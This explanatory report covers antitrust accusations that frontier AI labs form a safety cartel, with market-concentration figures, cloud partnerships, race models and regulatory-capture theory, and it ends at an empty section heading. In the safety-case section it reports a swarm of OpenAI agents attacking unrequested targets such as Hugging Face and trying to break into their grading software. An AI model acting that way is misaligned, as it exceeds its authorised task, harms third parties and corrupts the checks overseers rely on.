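# Industry concentration in AI and the accusation that leading labs form a safety cartel

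## What are the leading AI labs accused of?

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies had agreed with each other to slow the development of AI (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, Fortune, 2026). The suit is part of a longer dispute over whether the safety measures these companies call for protect the public or the companies.

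The accused companies are frontier labs, which develop AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. A model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT, and building one at this level takes specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and more money than most companies can raise. Several frontier labs also warn that their own technology is dangerous. They ask governments for rules, and since September 2026 their leaders have talked openly of slowing down together. Most businesses in history have fought such limits, as Axios observed in an article that Ya Libnan reposted as *AI leaders beg* (2026). The labs say they make these requests because the danger is so great. Their critics answer that rules and joint restraint would shield the labs from competitors, and some invoke antitrust law, the American term for the law against agreements and conduct that suppress competition.

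### The parties

Eight companies and two American enforcement bodies appear throughout the dispute.

- Anthropic makes the Claude models and is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), called on frontier labs to slow down together.
- OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei on the day the essay appeared, 12 September.
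- Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and makes the Gemini models. Demis Hassabis, its co-founder and chair, also gave Amodei his support that day.
- SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is Elon Musk's AI company and makes the chatbot Grok.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, develops models of its own. The subscribers did not sue it.
- Microsoft sells cloud computing and was an early investor in OpenAI. ChatGPT users brought a separate case over its cloud deal with OpenAI, and a federal judge threw out their antitrust claim, as Law360 reported in *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.
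- Amazon also sells cloud computing, and is a major investor in Anthropic.
- Mistral is a French developer, much smaller than the American labs. In a statement that The Indian Express quoted, it accused some established companies of "pushing for regulation designed to favour them over competitors".
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is a US agency that enforces antitrust and consumer protection law. Andrew Ferguson chairs it.
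- The Department of Justice (DOJ) enforces antitrust law through its Antitrust Division and, unlike the FTC, can bring criminal charges. Stanley Woodward, who heads the division, has offered a meeting to any frontier lab with a concern about cooperating on safety.

### Concentration, capture and cartel

Critics make three charges against the leading labs, often together. The charges concern different acts by different people, and evidence for one may not support another.

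The concentration charge is that too few companies control frontier AI. It concerns the structure of the industry, so it can be true even if no company has done anything wrong. Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, ask why companies that compete for capital largely decide how fast to proceed. They also point out that universities increasingly depend on private companies for access to frontier models and computing power. Federal Trade Commission Chairman Ferguson is less worried about concentration among the labs themselves. In August 2026, he called competition among the developers of language models "pretty ferocious" and cited their almost weekly releases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He saw a larger risk in the supply of chips, power and construction.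 When his interviewer pressed him on whether four or five major labs were enough, he declined to name a number.

Critics accuse the leading labs of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public. They say the labs' warnings push lawmakers towards rules that established companies can afford and newcomers cannot. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators who work inside the labs. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, called the plan regulatory capture and described its requirements as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He reasons that an audit that costs every developer the same amount takes a much larger share of a small developer's budget.

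A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to limit competition among themselves, for example on price, output or innovation. The subscribers allege that the labs agreed to hold back their own progress, so customers will get less improvement for the same subscription fee. The CBS News article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the plaintiffs' argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

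Concentration, regulatory capture and a cartel can each occur without the other two, as the example of a town's bakeries shows. Suppose ovens cost so much that only four bakers opened a shop. They undercut one another every week and never speak. The town's bread trade is concentrated, but there is no cartel, and nobody has captured the town council. Now suppose ovens are cheap and forty bakeries open. The largest persuades the council to require a fire-safety system that costs the same for a shop with one oven as for a shop with twenty, and small bakeries close. This is capture, even though there were many bakers and they had no agreement with each other. Finally, suppose the council is not involved, and the forty bakers meet and promise each other not to bake on Sundays. They have formed a cartel in an unconcentrated trade, although forty people will find it harder than four to hold each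 other to a promise.

Only the cartel charge, by itself, accuses anyone of breaking antitrust law. American law allows an industry to have few companies if they got there by competing. It also allows companies to ask the government for rules that suit them, even when competitors ask together, a protection lawyers call petitioning immunity. Fortune reported that the subscribers do not object to the labs' asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption, a statute that would place defined conduct outside antitrust law. They object to what they say the labs have already agreed to without an exemption.

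The charges can still reinforce each other, and Ferguson's main complaint is about the combination. In September, he gave his personal opinion that the companies were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). If they also obtained an antitrust exemption, the rules would keep newcomers out while the incumbents would be allowed to stop competing with each other. Journalists call this a moat. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the request for an exemption "a ruse".

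In other respects the charges conflict. In the Tom's Hardware article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun, director of the anti-monopoly group Open Markets Institute Europe, says that the labs "don't have huge moats". The same article cites an estimate from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, that the leading closed American models are only a little over four months ahead of their open-weight competitors, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and adapt them. If that estimate is right, the concentration charge looks weaker than the small number of famous labs would suggest. But the motive for regulatory capture looks stronger, because a company with a secure lead has less to gain from a rule that hampers its competitors.

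A narrow lead is also a problem for the cartel charge. If four labs slowed down by themselves, their customers might find equally good models elsewhere within months, and the labs would gain little. Their agreement would last only if the law bound outsiders too. Amodei does want a law that binds everyone. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote in November. A lab that fears an accident would want such a law because a careless developer outside the agreement could do as much damage as one inside it. A cartel would also want it, to stop outsiders from taking its customers, so a lab's support for the law doesn't by itself show which motive it has.

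### Agreements and decisions made alone

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute of 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that decides on its own to hold back a product does not violate Section 1, however much its customers lose, because it has made no agreement. The subscribers accept this. According to The Indian Express, they say any one lab may choose to slow down, but competing labs may not agree to do so together.

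Anthropic, for example, recently delayed the pre-training of its next model, the long first stage of building it, by six weeks, according to the Axios article in Ya Libnan. Section 1 does not apply if Anthropic's managers made that decision independently. If they had promised OpenAI the delay in return for a similar one, however, the delay would be part of an agreement between competitors, which a court could examine.

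In practice, it is hard to know which of these has happened. Competitors can make an agreement without writing anything down, and a court can infer one from what they said and did. But companies also copy each other. A baker who sees the shop across the street close on Sundays may decide there is little trade to lose by closing too. Courts do not treat such parallel conduct as an agreement without further evidence. When one chief executive publicly calls for restraint and others reply within hours that they agree, it is unclear whether they have bound themselves to anything or only voiced an opinion. This matters a good deal for the subscribers, who built their complaint from the companies' public statements, as Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

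Once a court finds an agreement, it must decide how strictly to judge it. Under the per se rule, some agreements are illegal without any inquiry into their effects. Price-fixing is the standard example. Competitors who fix a price cannot defend themselves by proving that the price was fair or that they spent the proceeds well. Courts reserve this rule for agreements that, in their experience, almost always harm competition.

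Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing each agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition, usually within a defined market. The defendants may then point to a benefit, such as a product that none of them could have made alone, and the plaintiff may reply that a less restrictive agreement would have produced the same benefit. These cases are slow, expensive and hard for plaintiffs to win, so the choice of rule often largely decides the outcome.

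Labs that defended a slowdown under the rule of reason would also have to argue that it helped competition. If the bakers stopped baking on Sundays because the fire brigade does not work that day, the town would benefit from fewer fires. It is much less obvious that competition in bread would benefit, unless, say, people bought more bread once they trusted the bakeries not to burn down.

Antitrust risk also depends on what the competitors agree about. In 2014 the FTC and the DOJ stated that companies could share technical information about cyber threats with little antitrust risk if they designed the exchange properly. Some commentators take this as a model for cooperation on AI safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* accepts the model for warnings about technical threats and vulnerabilities, but cautions that the 2014 statement does not necessarily cover coordination on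 the pace of development, capabilities or the timing of releases. Labs that share warnings can still develop models as fast as before, but a pacing agreement, in which labs agree to slow the development of more capable models while safety work catches up, would limit what they compete on.

### The safety case for slowing down

Critics call the following reasoning a pretext. AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and Amodei believes this has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026. He argues that the process, if left unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. He also points to an incident in July in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including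 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to break into the software that graded their performance. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks extra time would have helped little in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive or cheat in ways worth studying, but that researchers could now use even a year or two to learn how such behaviour arises and how to prevent it. A lab that slows down alone risks losing its place to a competitor, a pressure that senior employees of several labs acknowledged in a joint statement in July, so the labs are looking for a way to slow down together. They would keep training models, but slowly enough for companies to make them safe and for outside evaluators to check the result.

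The attack on Hugging Face happened, and it can alarm people who don't trust the labs' predictions. The forecast of what comes next is less certain, and Amodei himself presents it as a worry. Critics have tended to question the position of the people making the case more than its content. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, remarks that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive asked for a slower one, and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf and von Thun both remain critics, but Karpf is willing to grant that the concern is genuine, and von Thun told Tom's Hardware that many of these views about safety are "very genuinely held".

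The critics are right that sincerity does not answer the charges. An honest person can propose a rule that only large companies can afford to follow, and good faith does not change the fact that competitors have made an agreement. Amodei comes closest to describing what the plaintiffs complain of when he recommends coordinated pacing, which he writes would give the labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Labs are unlikely to accept a slowdown that would weaken their competitive position, so the plan could hardly work without that condition. But the fear of losing that position also drives each lab to improve its product, and the subscribers say they are paying for that improvement.

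## How concentrated is frontier AI, and would fewer developers be safer?

How much a lab fears losing its position depends on how many competitors could take its customers, and estimates of that competition differ widely. By one estimate, the AI model market is about as competitive as one with nine equal-sized companies. By another, two companies receive two-thirds of the revenue.

### Measuring concentration

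To measure concentration, an economist must first define a market, the set of products that buyers treat as substitutes. Antitrust agencies often test a proposed market by asking whether one company that controlled every product in it could profitably raise prices a little. If the increase would be unprofitable because too many buyers would switch to something outside the market, the agency must widen it.

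The choice can decide a case. The DOJ cleared the merger of the photo libraries Getty Images and Shutterstock in February 2026, partly because AI image generators had become serious competitors to both, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026). Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) cleared it only on condition that the companies sell Shutterstock's editorial business.

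How concentrated the AI industry looks depends on how the market is defined. Someone who uses Claude to plan a holiday could easily switch to Gemini or a free chatbot, but a software company that needs the best coding model has fewer choices. A market defined as "AI models" includes both buyers and dozens of developers, while one defined as "the most capable coding models" may have only a handful of sellers.

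The US agencies generally measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares. In a market with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the index is 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000. Because of the squaring, the company with 40 per cent adds sixteen times as much as the company with 10 per cent. A market with a single seller scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would have the same score, so the example market is about as concentrated as one with three and a third equal companies.

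The DOJ and FTC's 2023 merger guidelines, which are still in force, class a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, so the example is far above the threshold. Five equal companies would also exceed it, at 2,000, but six would not, at 1,667. Under *Guideline 1*, the agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves the market above 1,800, although the companies can rebut the presumption. If the two smallest companies in the example merged, the index would rise by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400, to 3,400.

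The 1,800 line first appeared in 1982. *The Structural Presumption* (Wohlleben, 2025) recounts that the agencies raised it to 2,500 in 2010 and restored it in 2023, and that Ferguson decided to keep the 2023 guidelines, partly for stability.

A high concentration index is only a rough guide to how companies behave. Wohlleben found that a stricter threshold did not seem to improve detection of "coordinated effects", where a merger makes it easier for the remaining companies to act together. The subscribers allege this kind of harm, but they blame it on an agreement rather than a merger. The economist Carl Shapiro also pointed out that concentration can rise because efficient companies win customers, which is how competition is supposed to work.

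### Who has the customers

Most figures on AI market shares come from private companies, which count different things. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment to American businesses, measures the share of its customers that pay each AI company. In September 2026, 43.8 per cent paid Anthropic, 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI and less than 1 per cent paid Mistral, according to Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*. Anthropic's share rose to 44.8 per cent in October, while OpenAI's was unchanged (Inc. Russia, 2026). Google's share was 4.5 per cent in January (Ramp, 2026).

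These percentages are not market shares, because a company can pay several vendors. In September, 55.9 per cent of Ramp's customers paid for any AI, but the figures for Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 84.4, so at least 28.5 per cent paid both. That is more than half of the companies that bought AI. Ramp's customers are also not typical of American business. Axios' *Anthropic subscription surge cuts into OpenAI's lead* (2026) noted that they lean towards early adopters of technology and that Ramp's data leave out employees who use free tools. ChatGPT still led among consumers in February, when that article appeared.

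Spending gives something closer to a true market share. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40 per cent of what businesses spent on language models and OpenAI 27 per cent. The estimate covered only spending through APIs, which let customers' software send requests to a model, and excluded chatbot subscriptions. The squares of those two shares add up to 2,329, so the market Menlo described was highly concentrated even before counting Google and other developers. Menlo profits if Anthropic looks dominant to other investors, but the two companies were also far ahead in Ramp's separate data.

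Akimitsu (2026), an economist at the State University of New York, found a much lower figure in the preprint *Artificial Intelligence*, using data from OpenRouter, which lets developers send requests to many companies' models. On 20 July 2026, the largest provider had 19 per cent of usage there, no other reached 16 per cent, and the index was about 1,150. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 per cent of activity.

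The gap between 1,150 and 2,329 has at least two causes. OpenRouter attracts developers who want to try many models, so it probably makes the market look more open than it is for a bank with a single supplier. OpenRouter's shares also measure use, and a million requests to a cheap Chinese model bring in much less money than a million requests to Claude. Akimitsu acknowledges that one platform doesn't represent the whole market. He also leaves the smallest providers out of the sum of squared shares, so his figure is too low, though probably not by much.

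He cites a still lower figure of about 490, based on the research institute Epoch AI's count of the frontier models that each organisation released in 2025, 164 in total. That count gives a model hardly anyone uses the same weight as one that runs in thousands of companies, and few of the 164 can have been among the most capable at the time. The figure is good evidence that many organisations can train a large model, but little evidence of whether a customer who needs the best one has a choice.

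### Chips, cloud and models

Akimitsu's larger argument is that the public debate is about the least concentrated part of the industry. Concentration rises with almost every step away from the customer. Models run in data centres that cloud companies rent out. The data centres use accelerators, the specialised chips that do AI's arithmetic, and those chips depend on a few suppliers of memory, assembly and machinery.

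| Layer | Largest suppliers | HHI | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model use on OpenRouter | 19% for the largest | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% for the largest three | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% for the largest three | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% for the largest | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| AI accelerators | about 86% for the largest | at least 7,400 | at most 1.4 |
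| Advanced packaging | 90% for TSMC | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% for ASML | 10,000 | 1 |

Akimitsu gives no index for accelerators, so the figure here is the square of the share held by Nvidia, the largest supplier. It can only be too low, because it leaves out the other suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC does nearly all advanced packaging, which joins an accelerator's processor to its memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips.

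The cloud figure warrants more caution than the chip figures. It covers everything companies rent from the cloud, including storage for ordinary websites, and Akimitsu labels it a stand-in for the computing capacity he wanted to measure. The market for chip clusters large enough to train a frontier model may well be more concentrated than 1,410 suggests.

A dominant supplier can hurt its customers by raising its price or by refusing to sell. Akimitsu shows that the effect of a price rise depends on the input's share of the product's cost. If chips make up half the cost of training a model, a 10 per cent increase in their price adds about 5 per cent to the total. If an obscure metal in the chips makes up a thousandth of the cost, doubling its price adds only about 0.1 per cent, but the chips could not be made without it. The accelerator maker can hurt a lab in both ways, since chips are expensive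 and the lab cannot train without them.

Akimitsu concludes that antitrust law cannot reach the worst bottlenecks because they are abroad or controlled by states. This is a fair point about ASML, TSMC and China's near-monopoly of gallium, a metal used in chips, but Nvidia and the largest cloud providers are American companies. Ferguson said he saw more antitrust risk in chips, power and construction than among the labs. That fits the numbers, and he has the authority to act on the risk in chips.

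### The cloud companies' stakes in the labs

The layers are harder to judge because some of the companies in them own parts of others. Microsoft owns roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI, with rights to its intellectual property until 2032 and a share of its revenue until 2030, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article critical of the labs. Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, both own part of Anthropic. Amazon's stake added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026, and Alphabet recorded about $28.7 billion of unrealised gains on AI investments that quarter.

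These holdings can soften competition without any agreement between the companies. Suppose Google owned a tenth of Anthropic and a customer worth $100 in profit to either company left Gemini for Claude. Google would lose $100 and get back $10 through its stake. It would also earn something on the computing if Anthropic served that customer from Google's data centres. Google would still rather keep the customer, but it would have slightly less reason to compete for them. Amazon has a weaker version of this conflict because it sells its own models but earns far more from the cloud.

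Defenders of the partnerships reply that OpenAI and Anthropic might not exist at their current scale without them, because few other investors could have supplied both the money and the data centres. They argue that the two labs compete harder with powerful backers than they would if they could not afford chips.

The FTC opened an inquiry into these partnerships in 2024, and its staff published their findings in January 2025 as *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. They found that the cloud companies had obtained rights to a share of the labs' revenue and some consultation and control rights, and that the labs had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for a lab to change cloud provider and harder for other developers to obtain computing power and engineers. They also warned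 that the cloud companies could learn sensitive technical and business information unavailable to their competitors. The staff did not conclude that any of the partnerships broke the law.

In Britain, the CMA examined the same three partnerships under merger law and decided in 2024 and 2025 that none qualified for a full investigation. It thought Microsoft could materially influence OpenAI's policy but had not taken control of the company. These decisions concerned the CMA's power to review the deals, so they did not settle whether the deals were good for competition.

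Neither agency has pressed the matter much further. In September 2026 the FTC confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, but it concerns risks to consumers, not the partnerships (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). The CMA finished its investigation of the cloud market in the first half of 2026 and opened a new one into Microsoft's software licences.

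Private plaintiffs have had little success either. ChatGPT users sued Microsoft over its cloud deal with OpenAI, claiming that OpenAI's obligation to buy computing only from Microsoft had restricted supply and raised the price of their subscriptions. Microsoft answered that the partnership had promoted competition. JD Journal's *AI Users Launch Antitrust Class Action Against Microsoft Over OpenAI Deal* (2025) reports that OpenAI had started buying from Google as well by the time the users sued, so they had to argue that Microsoft could bring the old terms back. The judge dismissed their antitrust claim.

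Large companies can also absorb a competitor without buying it. In a hire-and-license deal, the company recruits a start-up's founders and engineers and takes a non-exclusive licence to its technology. American law requires companies to notify the antitrust agencies of large acquisitions, but many hire-and-license deals fall outside the requirement. Nvidia made a $20 billion deal of this kind with Groq, which designs chips for running AI models. Ferguson said in January 2026 that the FTC had begun to examine whether companies were structuring such deals to avoid notification, and several senators asked both agencies to investigate.

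### Signs of competition

The labs' best answer to the concentration charge is that no lab has been able to keep a lead. In January 2026, 35.9 per cent of Ramp's customers paid OpenAI and 19.5 per cent paid Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that by April Anthropic was ahead for the first time, by 34.4 per cent to 32.3. Ramp later changed its method, so the spring and autumn figures are not exactly comparable, but Anthropic still led under the new method.

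The concentration index can miss large shifts in market share. If one company has 70 per cent of a market and another has 30, the index is 5,800. If they swap places the next year, the index is still 5,800, even though the first company has lost more than half of its customers. Two companies that can take this many customers from each other are not behaving much like a cartel, though they could still leave little room for a third.

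Customers also seem able to leave. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* found that the heaviest users of AI buy from several vendors at once, and that some businesses have moved work to cheaper models, such as those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Ramp Economics Lab has also heard that customers have more bargaining power than OpenAI and Anthropic when negotiating contracts. One reason may be that the labs depend on so few of them. About 1 per cent of the businesses in Ramp's data account for 80 per cent of the spending on the two companies, so losing a handful of those customers would immediately hurt a lab's revenue.

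Labs charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and the average price of a million tokens in Ramp's data fell by 21 per cent in October. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* attributed an earlier fall to lower frontier prices, along with improvements in efficiency and quality. Businesses still spent 1.65 per cent more on AI in October than in September, according to Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

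Falling prices are weaker evidence of competition than they seem, because even a monopolist usually lowers its price when its costs fall. Shrinking profit margins at the labs would be better evidence, but margins can't be calculated from the payment data. It is more persuasive that customers can negotiate and do switch labs.

Open-weight developers limit how far the leaders can raise prices. Mozilla estimated that open-weight models lag the leading ones by a little over four months, close to Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of about three months on average. Both organisations compared scores on standard benchmarks, and a model can match a competitor's scores and still be less reliable in daily work. The lag also doesn't measure what customers will pay for the newest model. A customer may be content with a model a few months old at a tenth of the price, or may pay for the newest one because its programmers'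 time is worth more than the tokens.

Some economists expect the present rivalry to fade. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) argued that the market for the most advanced models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everybody more cheaply than several could. A model costs a great deal to train and very little to copy. If training costs $1 billion and each customer costs $1 to serve, a company with 100 million customers spends $11 on each. Two companies that split those customers evenly spend $21 on each, and whichever gains more customers can charge less than the other. The scarcity of engineers, data and computing power adds to the effect.

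Three years later there are still several frontier labs, so the tendency has been weaker or slower than the argument might suggest. Investors have covered the training costs of labs that are behind, and demand has grown fast enough to support more than one lab. Ramp now sees far fewer new business customers than before. If growth slows further and investors become less patient, some labs may be unable to pay for another generation of models.

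### Would fewer labs race less?

Most antitrust lawyers would regard concentration in frontier AI as bad. Some people who worry about AI accidents are less sure, because a lab with few competitors has less reason to hurry. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* lists this as a possible benefit of concentration, and also lists the usual harms of monopoly.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then researchers at Oxford, modeled the idea mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, n teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster and every team gets nothing.

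A team values its own safe victory at 1 and another team's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe. If e is 1, it considers another team's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that gives up a little safety is more likely to win, by that amount divided by μ, and winning in place of a competitor is worth e × s to it. Against this, it wins with probability 1/n, and when it does its AI will now be a little less safe. The gain and the loss balance when

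s = μ / (n × e),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and there is an even chance of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. A single team has nobody to race and chooses full safety.

More information makes the race more dangerous. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by e, because giving up more speed would tempt the team behind to cut safety and overtake it. Leads shrink as more teams compete. With the same values as before, the average chance of disaster is about 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five.

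Adding teams does not always raise the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, c, it chooses a safety level of c / (1 + e(n − 1)), where e is enmity and n is the number of teams. When enmity is 0.1 and μ is 1, the average chance of disaster is about 39 per cent with two teams and 37.5 per cent with three. The risk falls because the best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two, and so chooses a higher safety level. At high enmity, adding a third team no longer lowers the risk.

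In the first formula, the number of teams, n, and their enmity, e, appear only as a product, so halving the teams' hostility to each other's success reduces the danger as much as halving the number of teams. Someone who accepts the model could therefore ask for a law or treaty that lowers the stakes of losing, without changing the number of labs.

The model also assumes that the race ends when one team wins. In the AI industry so far, a lab that falls behind can regain the lead within months, so it has less reason to gamble everything on one release. Some researchers think self-improving AI systems will eventually give one lab a lead that no one can close. If they are right, the model may describe the coming years better than it describes the past few.

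Having fewer labs could also reduce accidents without any race, because a lab can do harm without winning one, as OpenAI did when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Suppose each frontier lab has an independent 2 per cent chance each year of causing a serious accident. With four labs, the chance of at least one accident in a year is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8 per cent. With two, it is about 4 per cent. But this holds only if the remaining labs are as careful as before and do not expand to do the work of the ones that closed. Two labs that each run twice as many agents may cause about as many accidents as four.

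Closing American labs would not be enough to leave only a few developers. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in Epoch AI's count for 2025, and American organisations released 68. A merger between OpenAI and Anthropic would reduce the number of American developers by one and leave the number of Chinese developers unchanged.

### Power in a few hands

The case against having few developers is that they could have too much power. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025), which advocates systems that combine many specialised models, argues that concentrating so much power in so few organisations is contrary to democratic principles. A company that supplied most of a country's AI could decide which businesses got the best models, what the models would refuse to do and whose values they reflected. Labs already make some of these choices when they restrict access to a model, but customers who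 object can still switch to another lab.

The same paper argues that frontier companies have an incentive to test too little and under-report risks so that they can release models sooner, and it presents this as a danger of concentration. But the pressure to release quickly comes largely from competitors, so the point supports the race model at least as well. A monopolist would have less reason to rush, though it would also have less to fear from being caught under-testing or under-reporting, since its customers could not leave.

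Dependence on a few suppliers also creates a practical danger. Akimitsu cites research by Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), which found that when natural disasters struck suppliers, their customers suffered large losses, especially when the suppliers made specialised inputs that were hard to replace. If hospitals, banks and power companies all ran on one lab's model, a flaw in that model would affect all of them, and an attacker who found a way to manipulate it could attack them all the same way. With five models in use, the same discovery would affect perhaps a fifth of these institutions, unless the models shared the flaw because their developers had trained them on similar data. Even a lab that rarely fails is therefore less safe than it seems if everyone depends on it, because its failures would be much larger.

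*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* suggests that governments may need to regulate the most advanced developers as public utilities, like water or electricity companies. A regulator would let them stay large but limit what they could charge or require them to serve everyone on fair terms. This could in principle combine a slower race with public control, but it relies on the regulator being stronger than the company. The economist Luigi Zingales argued in 2017 that market power gives companies the means and the motive to seek political power. A sole supplier of advanced AI would have more money for lobbying than any water company, and its regulator might have to rely on it for the expertise to judge whether its models were safe.

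## How could safety rules protect incumbents, and who says they do?

Long before AI labs existed, economists worried about regulators serving the companies they oversee. University of Chicago economist George Stigler stated the classic version of this concern in 1971, and two 1983 articles supplied the rest of the theory that critics of the labs now rely on.

### Why companies ask for rules

Stigler argues in *The theory of economic regulation* that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry with political influence could ask the government for cash, but Stigler expected it to prefer protection from new competitors. American oil refiners, for example, obtained quotas on imported oil rather than a subsidy, which would have attracted new refiners who wanted a share of it. Stigler put the cost of the quotas to American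 consumers at $5 billion a year or more, when $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the industry just as well.

Consumers put up with this because each loses little. Five billion dollars was about $25 per American at the time, too little to make most people study oil policy, while the refiners had a strong reason to study it. Voters also mostly elect representatives instead of deciding single issues, so they rarely get the chance to reject a quota.

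Stigler tested the idea on trucks, which were taking freight from the railways in the early 1930s, when every state limited their weight. He found that the limits depended on who stood to gain as well as on the quality of the roads. States allowed heavier trucks where many farmers owned them, and were stricter where railways carried freight over short distances, at which trucks competed best. The three factors together explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

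Stigler's article is now almost synonymous with regulatory capture, although, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, he never used the phrase in it. A ProMarket essay on the article's fiftieth anniversary lists its weaknesses, starting with the charge that Stigler "overclaims". The economist Sam Peltzman prefers a milder version, in which even a rule that improves health or safety can harm competition, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). The US requires drug companies to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which is expensive and far easier for large companies to afford than for small ones. The banking reforms of 2010, which Congress passed to make banks safer, drove out many small banks. Peltzman's version suits the AI dispute better, because under it a safety rule can both prevent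 accidents and protect the largest labs.

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the FTC, explains how such rules find enough supporters to pass. When Yandle reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, he was surprised that some industry representatives feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly ones. He compares such regulations to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because their legal competitors must shut for the day. The bootleggers need only a public concern that gives politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and don't have to share the Baptists' beliefs or even speak to them.

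In AI, one company can be both the Baptist, who supports a law on moral grounds, and the bootlegger, who profits from it. A lab's chief executive may fear an uncontrolled system and also run a business that would profit from a strict law. We can't tell from Yandle's account which consideration motivates the executive, or whether the fear is justified.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) shows that a company can profit immediately by making its competitors' business more expensive, even if none of them closes. Its examples include exclusive dealing, industry-wide wage contracts and government regulation. By contrast, a company that sells below cost to ruin its competitors loses money at once and may never recover it. Salop and Scheffman note that a mandatory product standard may shut out competitors and cost the dominant company almost nothing.

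In their model, a dominant company competes with a fringe of small ones. When it costs the fringe more to supply each unit, the fringe sells less and the price rises. If the dominant company keeps its own output unchanged, the price rises by this fraction of the fringe's extra cost per unit:

(1 − σ)εₛ / ((1 − σ)εₛ + ε)

Here σ is the dominant company's market share, ε is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises 1 per cent, and εₛ is the percentage by which the fringe expands its sales when the price rises 1 per cent. If the dominant company has 60 per cent of the market, ε is 1 and εₛ is 2, the fraction is 0.8 / 1.8, or about 0.44. A rule that adds $1 to the fringe's cost per unit then raises the price by about 44 cents, and the dominant company profits as long as the rule costs it less than that per unit. The fraction shrinks as σ approaches 1, so a company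 with almost the whole market gains less from such a rule than one with strong small competitors.

### Fixed costs and size thresholds

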